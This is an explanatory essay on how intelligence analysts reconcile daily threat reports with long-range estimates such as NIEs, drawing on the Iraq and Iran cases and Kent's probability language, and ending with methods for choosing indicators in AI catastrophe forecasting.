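# Reconciling frequent threat reports with long-range assessments in intelligence and AI risk forecasting

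## Frequent reports and long-range assessments: what each is for

Intelligence services produce two main kinds of judgement about threats. Frequent reports, which the services call current intelligence, are short accounts of what has just happened, issued daily to monthly or straight after an event. Long-range assessments, which they call estimative intelligence, contain judgements of how a threat will develop over months or years and come out once a year or less often. In the United States, the best-known examples are the President's Daily Brief (PDB), the daily intelligence report to the president, and the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), a formal assessment that the intelligence agencies agree on, with dissents recorded. Organisations that study the risks of advanced AI now publish both kinds too.

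Frequent reports and long-range assessments can give a reader different pictures of the same threat. After US intelligence failed over Iraq's weapons, a presidential commission examined both the daily reports and the long studies. A senior intelligence officer told the commission that policymakers were sometimes surprised when a longer study gave a different view from the daily brief. The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) says in its opening letter that the headlines and repetition in the president's daily briefings had overstated the case that Iraq was rebuilding its weapons programmes. The long study on the same subject, the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, was itself wrong in most of its main conclusions.

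The standing judgement is the conclusion of the latest long-range assessment, and it remains in force until someone amends or replaces it. Most problems arise when a new frequent report seems to contradict the standing judgement and the reader has to decide which to act on. That is hard without knowing how the processes for producing the two differ.

| | Frequent report | Long-range assessment |
|---|---|---|
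| Main reader | A president, minister or duty officer who needs today's news | Senior officials who plan policy, forces or budgets; in the US, also the intelligence committees of Congress |
| Length | A paragraph to a few pages | Often around 50 pages, sometimes well over 100 |
| Evidence | The newest reporting, at times from a single source | All reporting on the subject, old and new, together with earlier analysis |
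| Forecast window | Hours to a few weeks | Months to a decade or more |
| Review | Editors and a few specialists, within hours or days | Every agency with a stake in the subject, over weeks or months |
| Shelf life | Until the next issue | Until the next edition or a formal amendment |

These are typical values, and individual documents vary. The 2002 Iraq estimate ran to 90 pages, nearly twice the usual length, yet the agencies finished it in under three weeks. A frequent report may also contain a forecast, which is an estimate even if the analysts don't call it one.

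### Separate offices for separate work

Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who headed the CIA's estimating staff from 1952 to 1967, divided intelligence into three parts in his 1949 book *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy*. Descriptive work covers things that change slowly, such as ports, railways, populations and the structure of an army. Current reporting follows recent changes and so keeps the description up to date. Evaluative work draws on both to judge what another state could do and will probably do.

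In the CIA's first years, a single Office of Reports and Estimates produced every sort of analysis, and the Korean War exposed how little of it was evaluative. Harold Ford, a former acting chairman of the council that now oversees NIEs, reports in *Estimative Intelligence* (1993) that, apart from current intelligence, the CIA prepared only one analytical paper on the eve of the invasion, a memorandum of 19 June 1950 on North Korea's capabilities. Its drafters judged the North strong enough to take Seoul but did not address whether it intended to try. A handful of junior analysts argued unsuccessfully for a serious warning of invasion. The North attacked six days after the memorandum. That autumn, neither the CIA nor military intelligence gave a clear warning as large numbers of Chinese troops moved into North Korea.

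President Truman appointed a new director, General Walter Bedell Smith, who broke up the old office. According to Donald Steury, who edited Kent's *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates* (1994), it was replaced by an Office of National Estimates to produce the new NIEs, with a research arm in an Office of Research and Reports. In January 1951 Smith added an Office of Current Intelligence, whose daily bulletin for Truman was an ancestor of the PDB. The three offices corresponded very roughly to Kent's three parts.

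The arrangement gave the estimators room to think. But Kent, in Steury's account, looked at the world as a historian and tended to see crises as blips in longer continuities, so his system was better suited to studying Soviet military economics than to anticipating sudden shifts or warning of attack. In September 1962 his office produced a special estimate arguing that the Soviet Union was unlikely to place offensive missiles in Cuba. The director, John McCone, disregarded his analysts and pressed for the reconnaissance flights that found the missiles.

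The Watch Committee was an interagency body dedicated to warning of attack. From the end of 1950 until the mid-1970s, it met weekly to review frequent reporting for signs that the Soviet Union or its allies were preparing to strike in the near future. Longer trends were outside its task.

Britain kept the two kinds of work closer together. The Joint Intelligence Committee, which dates from 1936 and has sat in the Cabinet Office since 1957, brings the heads of the intelligence agencies together with officials from the policy departments. They agree on a common text, and the same system has supplied ministers with both short weekly summaries and longer assessments.

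### Why one team rarely does both

The most obvious reason for the split is time. A 1994 study for the CIA found that analysts had to scan 200 to 300 documents in two hours each day to find the reports worth writing about. An estimate needs weeks of undisturbed work on top of that. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *National Intelligence Estimates*, which draws on a Senate inquiry, the agencies allowed two to three weeks for an urgent estimate, four to eight for a normal one and two months or more for a long one. The 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear programme took seventeen months. When the same people have both jobs, they put the daily deadline first. One Iraq analyst told the 2005 commission that he had given up long-term research and then stopped reading his own incoming reports, which he left to a junior colleague with no knowledge of the subject.

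Readers also push analysts toward short, frequent reports. Officials complain that NIEs are long and hard to read, and when a president asks about an item in the daily brief, analysts usually answer with another item in the brief. Managers reward work that reaches the president. A separate estimating office protects long-range work from this pressure, but it can't ensure that officials read the estimates.

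There is a reasonable case that long-range assessments are not worth the effort. John McLaughlin, who oversaw the estimates process as deputy director of central intelligence, told the staff of the 9/11 Commission that NIEs take a long time to prepare, that negotiation waters down their judgements, and that their conclusions may repeat papers already in circulation. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* presents his view alongside a 2004 internal review of the intelligence on Iraq. In that review, senior intelligence officials found that the drafters of an NIE are usually the analysts who wrote the earlier papers, and that they mostly compile existing judgements and debate disputed points.

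If the same analysts used the same sources for a run of daily items and then for an estimate, agreement between the two only weakly confirms either. But the objection overlooks that negotiating an NIE forces the agencies to confront and describe their differences, as the Congressional Research Service points out. A policymaker cannot get that description from a stack of daily items.

Organisations that follow advanced AI produce a similar range of documents, although no central director coordinates them. Developers publish frequent reports of two kinds: incident reports after a failure or breach, and misuse reports on people they have caught using AI models for fraud, hacking or propaganda. Scientific panels publish long-range assessments. The best known is the annual *International AI Safety Report*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Forecasters,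 including individual researchers, survey teams and users of prediction platforms, assign probabilities and dates to future capabilities and may revise them at any time. The system card, which a developer publishes with a new model to describe its capabilities, tests and risks, is harder to classify. Like a frequent report, it is prompted by an event, the model's release. But it can run past a hundred pages, and people keep relying on its judgements about risk for as long as the model is in use.

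### Likelihood, confidence and the forecast window

Some disagreements between reports are only about wording. In March 1951, an NIE called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Kent what odds the drafters had meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The answer jolted him, because he and his staff had read the phrase as meaning much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues on the Board of National Estimates, the panel that had overseen the text, what odds they had in mind. The lowest answer was about 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20. The Board had agreed on the phrase even though its members disagreed about how likely an attack was. Kent wrote in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he began to wonder whether the previous five months of estimates had the same flaw.

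His remedy was a short list of probability words with odds attached. "Probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12 points, and "almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6. Some colleagues, whom he called the poets, thought this precision was bogus, and he never got the list into the back of every NIE. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US agencies, eventually adopted the idea. Its *Analytic Standards* (2015) sets a seven-step scale on which "unlikely" means 20 to 45%, "likely" 55 to 80%, and "very likely" 80 to 95%. Analysts can therefore correctly call an event unlikely when its odds are nearly even.

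Friedman and Zeckhauser (2012) argue in *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence* that an analyst who has to find a place on a numerical scale before choosing a word might as well print the number. They read 379 declassified NIEs from 1964 to 1994 and found that only 16 contained any numerical expression of probability, even counting phrases such as "close to even". In another 70, the drafters discussed several outcomes without indicating, even in words, how probable each was. Kent answered the demand for exact figures by saying that the evidence seldom supports fine distinctions, which is a reason to give a range, and analysts can express a range in numbers.

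Likelihood is the chance that something is true or will happen. Confidence depends on how much evidence there is for that estimate, how good the evidence is, and how well the analyst understands the subject. Anyone can say with high confidence that a tossed coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. An analyst who knows almost nothing about a distant government might also give it a 50% chance of falling this year, but with low confidence. One well-placed source could move that estimate to 20% or 80%, while further study of an ordinary coin would barely change the estimate for heads. A reader can therefore use the stated confidence to judge how much the next frequent report might change an estimate.

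Practice has often blurred the distinction. The National Intelligence University, which trains US intelligence staff, lists the October 2002 Iraq estimate among those that used confidence language without explaining it. The 2007 Iran estimate did define its terms. High confidence meant that a judgement rested on high-quality information, and low confidence meant that the evidence was too fragmentary for solid inference. But Friedman and Zeckhauser show that its main conclusions used "confidence" 19 times to convey how probable something was, and never gave both a probability and a confidence level for the same prediction. One conclusion, given with moderate confidence, was that Iran had not restarted its weapons programme by mid-2007. Readers could not tell whether the chance that the programme was running was 20% or 60%.

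ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, but they can give the two in separate sentences. For example, an analyst could write, "An attack this year is unlikely. We have low confidence in this judgement because it depends on one source whom nobody has been able to check."

A probability also needs a forecast window, the period within which a forecaster says an event may happen. Without one, the percentage has no definite meaning, because almost any event becomes more likely over a longer period. ODNI asks analysts to address the timing of an outcome along with its likelihood and nature. The 1951 estimate on Yugoslavia was unclear about the odds but did specify a window, the rest of that year. A 1990 NIE on the crisis in the Soviet Union set out four scenarios for the next year and gave each a rough probability. It is the only case in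 Friedman and Zeckhauser's collection where analysts put numbers on more than two outcomes.

Kent gave the example of analysts who thought it unlikely that Fidel Castro would try to shoot down an American U-2 spy plane before November 1965. By "unlikely", they would mean a chance of around 25%. If that window is taken as twelve months and the risk is spread evenly, the chance in any single month is about 2.4%. An analyst on the daily report could correctly have written that an attempt in the coming month was very improbable, while a colleague stood by one in four for the year. An actual 1964 NIE on the U-2 flights described a "significant and, over time, growing threat". That phrase gives neither odds nor a date, so no daily report could have confirmed or contradicted it.

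## How to draft a frequent report against a standing judgement

In Kent's U-2 example, the drafter of the daily report could have reconciled the two figures by adding one sentence that named the yearly estimate and explained that the day's news had not changed it. US analysts are formally required to write such sentences.

### The rule on change and consistency

The duty comes from Intelligence Community Directive 203, which also sets ODNI's scale of probability words. Under the seventh of its nine standards of tradecraft (analysts' working methods), analysts must explain whether their main judgements on a topic "are consistent with or represent a change from" earlier published analysis. If nobody has covered the topic before, they must say so.

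The explanation for a changed judgement can be short, but ODNI discourages stock phrases and wants the drafter to make clear whether the change came from new information or different reasoning. Suppose an agency raises its odds of a missile test. It may have done so because a satellite photographed a fuelled rocket, or because a new team reread last year's evidence and weighed it differently. Unless the drafter explains which, an official may mistake the new reading for new activity at the test site and respond to an event that never took place.

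Under the lighter rule for daily reports, drafters must note any change in a standing judgement but need not mention one that is unchanged. This spares readers from being told every day that nothing has changed, but when a report omits a judgement, they cannot tell whether the analyst checked it that morning or has not thought about it for months.

Pangea Research's *ATS 7*, a blog post on the seventh standard, describes a related mistake. An analyst measures each new report against an assessment made in January, but never compares all the evidence since then with the original conclusion. If the January figure was 20% and each of the next six monthly reports justified adding four points, the figure should be 44% by July, even though no single report seemed worth a note. Both figures count as "unlikely" on ODNI's scale. Reports that each leave the standing judgement unchanged can keep coming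 until it fails, as the Watch Committee's did in October 1973, when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. An analyst can guard against this by rereading the standing judgement on a fixed date each month, along with everything that has arrived since it was issued.

The rule's wording dates from January 2015. ODNI has since amended the directive twice, to require annual training in the standards and to strengthen the ombudsman who hears analysts' complaints about bias. Neither was aimed at the seventh standard. The Federation of American Scientists' public list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still gave the directive's date as 2015 in July 2026.

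The U.S. Congress has been more active. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) included sections on surveying analysts about objectivity and training them in the standards. A further bill would write the standards themselves into law, and the Senate Intelligence Committee recommended in August that it pass, in its *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

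Under that bill, most analytic products would need a separate section on their sources, uncertainties, assumptions, alternatives and relation to earlier judgements. The bill also omits the directive's permission to stay silent when nothing has changed. Items under 300 words and everything written for the President's Daily Brief would be exempt from the separate section. They would still have to meet the standards, but their drafters would not have to show how. The 2005 commission found that the faults of the Iraq intelligence were magnified in the Daily Brief.

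### Six steps, with an example from Iraq

ODNI's requirements and the commission's criticisms fit into six drafting steps, although ODNI does not prescribe an order. Iraq's attempt to buy high-strength aluminium tubes before the 2003 war shows how each step would work. Most US agencies took the tubes as compelling evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, but investigators concluded after the war that Iraq had wanted them for 81-millimetre rockets.

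1. State what is new, and keep it apart from what it might mean. That Iraq was trying to buy the tubes was information. That it wanted them for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, was a judgement. ODNI requires drafters to distinguish the two and to declare any assumption on which the argument depends.

2. Name the standing judgement that the news bears on, with its date. A drafter could have cited an interagency assessment of October 1997. Its authors thought Iraq would need five to seven years to produce enough material for a weapon. They had no firm evidence that work had restarted, so they could not tell whether the five to seven years had begun.

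3. Decide whether the news supports that judgement, weakens it or leaves it unchanged. It helps to ask how likely the same news would be if the standing judgement were correct. The tubes could have gone into centrifuges. But they had the same dimensions, and were made of the same material, as tubes in conventional rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. An Iraq with no nuclear programme might well have bought them too, so the purchase should have moved the 1997 judgement only a little.

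4. Count the independent sources. Two reports are independent only if a mistake behind one would not also be behind the other. When a foreign service, an embassy and a newspaper have all heard the same defector, they amount to one source, and a drafter who counts three will move the odds much too far. ODNI also wants to see what access and motives a source has, how old the information is, and which sources matter most to the conclusion.

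5. Give a probability and a forecast window. If the item covers the next month and the standing judgement covers the year, give a figure for each, so that the reader can compare like with like. Confidence goes in a separate sentence. ODNI also asks for indicators where they are appropriate. For the tubes, one would have been an order for parts that only a centrifuge needs.

6. Record dissent, with the dissenter's reason. The Department of Energy, whose laboratories held much of the government's knowledge of centrifuges, thought the tubes were probably for something else. A reader needed to know both that somebody disagreed and that the somebody was the Department of Energy.

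Most of the six steps take only a clause or a sentence each, which matters in an item of a hundred words. The Cipher Brief's *case for analytic tradecraft reform* cites Kent's view that analysis is useless if it arrives too late, and criticises ODNI for placing relevance to the decision-maker only fifth among its nine standards. ODNI does, however, ask analysts to apply the standards in a way that suits the product's purpose and timetable. The fourth step is slow, because tracing three reports to a common origin can take days. A drafter without time for this can write that the reports may share a source.

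### What went wrong in the daily briefs

The WMD Commission saw only a limited selection of the PDB articles on Iraq's weapons, so its findings show which faults occurred but not how common they were.

Some titles were more alarming than the text beneath them. A busy official may read little else, and a title has no room for qualifications. The commission proposed replacing titles with two- or three-word labels, such as "North Korea-Nuclear", that would name only the subject and leave the conclusion to the article.

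The drafters handled sources even less well. They attributed information to multiple sources without making clear that it rested very heavily on one of them. They also used information from a known fabricator months after the agencies had circulated a notice about that source. Readers could not detect either problem from the text.

Drafters often failed to explain the uncertainty behind a judgement, or even to say that it was uncertain. When a report contradicted the prevailing view, some dismissed it as a cover story or deliberate deception without giving grounds. This is how analysts treated Iraq's claim that the tubes were for rockets. That habit makes the third step pointless, because if an admission and a denial both count as confirming the standing judgement, no report can weaken it.

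Repetition then strengthened the effect. A daily series of short articles on one topic feels like growing confirmation, even when every article relies on the same source. The same information in one longer piece would affect a reader differently, because the drafter would have to explain how the reports were related.

An official who read the reports and asked questions about Iraq could unintentionally prompt a run of further items. Other officials saw the growing volume and could conclude that the subject had become more urgent, even though the new items only answered their colleague's questions. A drafter can prevent this by opening such an item with its origin: "This answers a reader's question. We have received no new reporting since 4 March."

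### The long estimate had faults of its own

The NIE of October 2002 also contained information from the known fabricator. Its judgements on biological weapons depended heavily on an informant code-named Curveball, who had invented his account of mobile weapons plants. Officials therefore could not have avoided fabricated information by ignoring the daily articles and relying on the NIE.

The estimate's format created problems that the daily brief did not have. Its length made it seem to rest on a great deal of evidence. The length also encouraged officials to stop after the Key Judgments, the summary at the front, which carried fewer caveats than the body. Phrases such as "most agencies believe" gave every agency's opinion equal weight. One senior official complained to the commission that the FBI's vote counted as much as the Department of Energy's, even when one clearly knew more about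 the subject.

Each product also affected how officials read the other. The estimate judged with only moderate confidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The commission thought that officials who had been reading confident daily articles may have read more certainty into the estimate than its drafters intended. Agreement between the articles and the estimate was weak confirmation, since both rested on the same thin reporting.

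The most useful frequent report that winter would have been one that weakened the standing judgement. After the estimate appeared, serious doubts about Curveball emerged inside the agencies. Nobody told Secretary of State Colin Powell, who was then preparing his speech to the United Nations on Iraq's weapons and trying to remove questionable material from it. A two-sentence item would have been enough: "The agencies now doubt the main source on mobile biological weapons plants. This weakens the October judgement that Iraq has them."

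### A first damage report from Iran, June 2025

The drafters of the Iraq articles left out the uncertainty. Analysts in June 2025 stated their uncertainty, but much of the public argument ignored it.

US forces struck Iran's nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June. Two days later, news organisations reported the main finding of a first damage assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence arm. Its analysts thought the strikes had set Iran's programme back by only a few months. The agency called the assessment preliminary and said it had low confidence in it. Critics of the strikes cited the estimate as an established finding, while the White House, which had already declared the sites destroyed, rejected it. On 25 June the CIA director, John Ratcliffe, said new intelligence showed that several key facilities had been destroyed and would take Iran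 years to rebuild.

So soon after an attack on buried sites, another week of imagery and intercepted messages could change such an estimate substantially. Most people in either camp who quoted the figure didn't mention that it was low-confidence. The two announcements also measured different things, since Iran might be able to build a weapon without first rebuilding every damaged plant.

A drafter cannot control leaks, but can make the caveat harder to remove by putting it in the same sentence as the estimate. If a report says "The strikes set the programme back by a few months" and puts its note on confidence further down, the estimate is easy to quote without the note. "It is too early to judge the delay; our first estimate is a few months" is harder to misuse. The report could then list what would settle the question, such as the condition of the underground halls and the whereabouts of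 the enriched uranium, and give a date for the next revision.

A year later, some legislators wanted a new long-range assessment to put such reports in context. JNS's *House panel advances intelligence bill requiring new Iran threat assessment* describes an amendment that the House intelligence committee approved in July 2026, about five months into another US military campaign against Iran. The amendment would require an NIE on the threat from Iran over the next five years, with an unclassified summary, within 180 days of becoming law. Without such an assessment, analysts have little to compare daily war reports against.

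### One agreed line, or several

Intelligence officers call an agency's published position on a topic its analytic line. Keeping to a single line spares officials from receiving conflicting odds piecemeal from different offices and having to sort out the differences themselves, usually without seeing the evidence. The 2005 commission wanted to spare them that work. A steady line also makes a change of mind visible, because the published position does not shift from week to week.

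Iraq is also the best argument against enforcing a standing judgement. Analysts began with the reasonable hypothesis that Iraq probably still had something to hide, because it had used chemical weapons, hidden its programmes from inspectors and never accounted for its old stockpiles. Over time they came to presume this was true, and started to require proof that the weapons did not exist. Items that fitted the judgement were published on weak evidence, which made the judgement look better supported. Several senior policymakers told the commission that they had sometimes waited weeks for an answer to a simple question because analysts did not want to admit that the agencies disagreed.

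ODNI's rule on the "analytic line" lets analysts depart from earlier judgements as long as they explain the departure. Under the same directive, they should not let previous judgements unduly constrain them when events call for a change, and they must tell readers about significant differences between agencies.

The commission thought dissents should appear in the daily products as well as in NIEs, because the daily products influence officials so strongly. It proposed a small staff under the Director of National Intelligence to make sure the PDB reflected sharp disagreements and the reasons for them. It did not want every item to go through a miniature NIE process, and pointed out that often only a few agencies would need to take part.

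It seems right for all agencies to cite the same standing judgement, because this gives the reader a fixed point of comparison. An agency that disagrees with the judgement needs only one sentence to say so, though it is harder to find someone willing to sign that sentence than to write it.

In *CIA retracts intel reports that agency says failed to meet standards*, Lyngaas (2026) reports that CIA Director Ratcliffe ordered 19 products retracted or substantively revised in February 2026. A presidential advisory board had picked them out of hundreds from the previous decade, and an internal review agreed that they fell short of the agency's standards, including political independence. The CIA published three of them. In The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*, a former executive reviewer of the President's Daily Brief examined those three and found clear judgements,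 cited reporting and no policy advocacy. The reviewer worries that analysts will learn from the episode which conclusions are acceptable. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute because they have not seen the other 16 products.

Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, makes the broader charge that analysts are learning to keep quiet because of firings and revoked security clearances. Curlee once delivered the PDB to the vice president and worked in the White House in 2025, so the account is first-hand, but it is also partisan. If the charge is even partly right, a daily item from this period that records no dissent is poor evidence that the agencies agree. Doubts can also go unheard without political pressure. The 2005 commission found no sign that such pressure had altered the analysis of Iraq, yet the doubts still failed to reach the people who needed them.

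### A sample item, before and after

In this invented example, the first version reproduces most of the faults that the commission found in the daily briefs.

> *Northland Ready to Resume Missile Tests*
>
> Multiple sources confirm that Northland is about to break its two-year halt to long-range missile tests. A technician at the Arden range said on 3 May that crews have orders to prepare a launch pad. An allied service and a Western embassy report the same orders, and newspapers in the capital have carried the story. Satellite images show fuel trucks arriving at the range. The government denies any plan to launch, in keeping with its record of deception. A test could come at any time.

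The drafter knew more than this. The allied service, the embassy and the newspapers had all got the story from the technician, and nobody had checked whether the technician had access to such orders. In January, the drafter's agency had published an estimate of a 25% chance of a test by the end of the year. The navy's analysts had looked at the same satellite images and seen a routine delivery. The denial was not evidence either way, because the government would have issued it whether or not it planned a launch. The item reads as follows with those facts included, and is almost the same length.

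> *Northland: missile tests*
>
> A technician at the Arden range reported on 3 May that crews have orders to prepare a launch pad. An allied service, an embassy and the press repeat his account, but only satellite images of fuel trucks support it independently. In January we put the chance of a test this year at 25%. We now put it at 35%, which is still unlikely, and the chance of a test by 30 June at 10%. Our confidence is low because nobody has checked the technician's access to this information. Navy analysts think the trucks are routine and would keep the estimate for this year at 25%.

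## How to draft a long-range assessment that can be updated

The revised Northland item could report a rise from 25% to 35% only because the January estimate had given a figure and an end date. The wording of a long-range assessment determines how easily anyone can compare it with later reports.

### The steps of an NIE

An estimate on a narrow question is easier to amend, because each new report bears on fewer of its judgements. Senior officials and members of Congress request most National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), and the National Intelligence Council (NIC), which runs the process, starts some itself. Treverton (2013), in *CIA Support to Policymakers*, a case study of the 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear programme, recounts that Congress asked for a "comprehensive" estimate and the NIC agreed to write three separate ones. But a narrow estimate may not answer the reader's question.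 Officials wanted to know how much to worry about all of Iran's nuclear work, and the 2007 estimate opened with a judgement on only part of it.

National intelligence officers, the NIC's senior specialists, then write the terms of reference, which set the main questions, the division of drafting and the timetable. The agencies comment on them. The questions need careful wording because readers can mistake a change of question between editions for a change of judgment. In May 2005 the agencies judged that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. The 2007 estimate began with a different question, whether Iran had a weapons programme running. A government can pause a programme and still intend to finish it, yet reporters asked why the agencies had been wrong for two years. Further down in the estimate, the drafters also answered the 2005 question, saying that Iran seemed less determined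 than they had thought.

The drafter is often an analyst on loan from another agency, usually the CIA. That analyst knows why each sentence reads as it does but returns to other work when the loan ends, so the reasons have to be written down. The Iran estimate ran to 140 pages with 1,500 source notes. If an agency withdraws a source, a later drafter can use such notes to find every judgement that depends on it. This is harder with the 2002 Iraq estimate, where the Senate Intelligence Committee found several places in which new judgements were built on old ones without carrying the old uncertainties forward.

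Coordination between agencies comes next. Each agency reviews the draft, and then their representatives go through it together line by line. For the Iran assessment, this took several rounds of several days each. Ford describes a "tyranny" of the draft text, because the version the NIC brings to the meeting dominates the discussion. Negotiated wording is harder to amend than a number whose origin the text explains, because changing one phrase may reopen the whole negotiation.

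An agency head who still disagrees can record a dissent and put alternative wording in the body of the estimate. According to the main text of the estimate on Iran, the country would probably be able to make enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb sometime between 2010 and 2015. The State Department's intelligence bureau thought this unlikely before 2013 because of technical and management problems. A dissent with a date and a reason helps whoever updates the estimate. If the centrifuges were still failing in 2011, for example, the bureau's date would look more likely to be right.

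Finally, the agency heads meet as a board, which can approve the text, revise it or send it back. After approval, even small edits become difficult. When President George W. Bush decided to publish the Iran judgements, the Director of National Intelligence made only trivial changes because the board had approved the text as written. Stephen Hadley, the national security adviser, also felt unable to rewrite it, since Congress would compare the two versions. A board can make later changes easier by agreeing, when it approves the text, when it will review the judgements and what would prompt an earlier review. It can then issue a supplement on one judgement without changing the rest.

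### New reporting on Iran in 2007

Thomas Fingar, the NIC's chairman, received the draft on Iran in early June 2007. Its conclusions were essentially those of 2005, and it needed only the board's approval. But the agencies had spent years trying to get better information on Iran, and in the first half of 2007 they began to receive it. So Fingar held the draft back, which annoyed people who had been promised an estimate.

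The drafters reassessed the old evidence alongside the new reporting, using each to evaluate the other, rather than just adding a paragraph about it. They considered whether Iran had planted the new information and wrote an annex of alternative explanations for it. A separate staff reviewed the draft before it went to the board on 27 November.

This work overturned the judgement on weapons design. The agencies now had high confidence that Iran had halted its weapons programme in autumn 2003, and moderate-to-high confidence that Iran was at least keeping open the option to develop nuclear weapons. They kept their estimate of when Iran could have enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb. That date mattered more for policy, because making the uranium would take longer than designing the weapon.

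The published judgements are a good model in several ways. A note at the front gave the period covered (ten years) and the cut-off date for intelligence (31 October 2007). It also stated the assumption that the goals and basic structure of Iran's leadership would stay much the same. A table at the end compared the main judgements with those of 2005.

Few people got as far as the table. The board had put the 2003 halt in the first sentence because it was the biggest change, in line with ODNI's rule on pointing out changed judgements. A footnote said that "nuclear weapons program" excluded Iran's declared uranium enrichment, the main target of US policy and UN sanctions. Iran's president called the estimate a great victory, and Bush wrote that support for new sanctions faded. Treverton thinks the summary should have opened with a warning about what the estimate left out. He also points out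 that it never explained that the supply of enriched uranium would determine how soon Iran could build a weapon.

The drafters could have put both points in the first sentence: "Iran will probably be able to make enough uranium for a bomb between 2010 and 2015, much as we judged in 2005, but we now believe it stopped designing the bomb in 2003." Treverton advises drafters to assume that their key judgements will become public, and the 2005 conclusion was already public. Once an old judgement is public, readers will compare the new one with it, even if the drafters don't.

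Intelligence officials were still repeating the main findings in early 2012, though they largely spoke for the agencies that had written the estimate. Those agencies had taken about four years to learn of the halt and were not sure they would quickly notice a restart. Frequent reports with no sign of weapons work would therefore have been only modest evidence that no such work was happening.

### What a later report can be compared with

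In the invented estimate on Northland, for example, the question needs an outcome that two people who disagree about Northland would score the same way. "Will Northland become more aggressive?" doesn't meet this standard, but "Will Northland launch a missile with a range above 5,000 kilometres by 31 December?" does if the estimate also names whose tracking data will be used to measure the range.

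An assumption is something the drafters treat as true without estimating its probability, for example that Northland's president will stay in office all year. If he leaves office, the 25% estimate no longer applies and someone has to make a new one. A driver is something that makes the outcome more or less likely, such as the engineers' need to try out a new engine or the government's fear of sanctions. Drivers can strengthen or weaken without invalidating the estimate, so readers need to know whether each one raises or lowers the probability.

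Indicators are observable signs that a driver is changing. "Increased activity at the range" is a poor indicator because an analyst who already expects a launch will see increased activity in almost anything. "Fuel trucks at the launch pad on three consecutive days" leaves less room for interpretation. The three-day threshold may be somewhat arbitrary, but setting it in advance stops an analyst from changing the standard after the trucks arrive.

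A conditional judgement states in advance what the new estimate will be if an event happens: "If Northland leaves the arms talks by 30 June, we will put the chance of a test this year at 50%." The drafters must decide how much the event would matter before they know whether it will happen. The same method works for whole scenarios. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* takes up a proposal by Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock to write clusters of short-range questions whose answers give early signs of which scenario is emerging.

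The estimate should also have a review date and a short list of events that would bring the review forward. Without a review date, analysts can stop using an accurate warning, as happened before India's nuclear test in 1974. The list has to be short because a long-range assessment that is reviewed after every minor event becomes another frequent report.

### Grabo's indicator lists

Cynthia Grabo, who worked for the Watch Committee for most of its existence, wrote the fullest account of indicators in a classified handbook of the early 1970s. An unclassified version appeared in 2002 as *Anticipating Surprise*. Before a crisis begins, analysts using her method list the steps that another state would probably take if it were preparing to attack. They draw on military logic, history, what they know of that state's doctrine, and how it behaved in recent crises. The list might include calling up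 reservists, moving ammunition forward, taking trucks from farms and emptying hospital beds. As reports come in, analysts match them against the list.

A report that reservists have lost their harvest leave means little by itself, but much more to someone who already has reports of missing trucks and empty hospital wards. Collectors can also use the list of steps to decide what to look for, and analysts can use it to remember to ask about steps that nobody has reported.

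Many indicators fit both deterrence and attack. A government that fears invasion, or wants to frighten a neighbour into giving way, also calls up reservists and moves ammunition. In the summer of 1968 Soviet forces massed around Czechoslovakia under cover of exercises, for which they called up reservists and took trucks from the harvest. These steps were consistent with putting pressure on the Czechoslovak leadership, but an invasion also required them, and the invasion came on the night of 20 August. Counting the indicators could not show whether the Soviets would invade, because most of them would have appeared either way.

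Drafters can reduce the ambiguity by writing the harmless explanation beside each indicator and asking how often the same step would occur if that explanation were true. Preparations that a government tries to hide deserve more weight, since a bluff works only if the other side sees it. Some ambiguity will remain, because the government itself may not have decided whether it is bluffing.

### Conditional trees

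Grabo's lists depend on analysts knowing how an army prepares for war. No such knowledge exists for an unprecedented outcome, and people who disagree about the outcome may also disagree about what would count as a sign of it. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in which the Forecasting Research Institute tried to choose indicators for such a case by asking which questions, once answered, would most change people's minds. The trial's long-range question was whether AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100.

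The researchers interviewed three superforecasters, people with exceptional records of accurate prediction, and 21 experts on AI and extinction risks. Each gave a probability for the long-range question, then named events that would change it substantially and were at least 10% likely. The researchers could then ask for a further event, assuming an earlier one had occurred, so the questions form a tree. They turned the answers into 75 questions with clear outcomes. One was whether by 2030 AI systems in some country will do any of several things, such as preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

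Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and what they would think about extinction if it did or did not happen. From these answers the researchers calculated the question's value of information, which measures how far its answer can be expected to shift the forecaster's view. The probabilities have to fit together. If *c* is the chance of the event, then

starting probability = *c* × (probability if it happens) + (1 − *c*) × (probability if it does not).

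Suppose a forecaster gives some outcome a 10% chance. Event A is 20% likely and would raise the forecast to 30%, so its absence must lower it to 5%. The forecast will move by 20 points one time in five and by 5 points otherwise, an average of 8. Event B would raise the forecast to 60% but is only 1% likely. The average movement for B is about one point, because B will almost certainly not happen and its absence would barely change the forecast. A is therefore the better indicator, although B would move the forecast more if it happened. Average movement in points is a simple version of the scores that McCaslin and colleagues report as percentages of the maximum possible value.

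They compared 13 of the new questions with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two prediction platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions due to be answered by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative, a statistically significant difference. Among those due between 2050 and 2070, the new ones were on average eleven times as informative, but that difference could have been due to chance. The best new question, about large-scale deaths caused by AI and an ineffectual response, scored 6.34%, compared with 0.28% for the best platform question.

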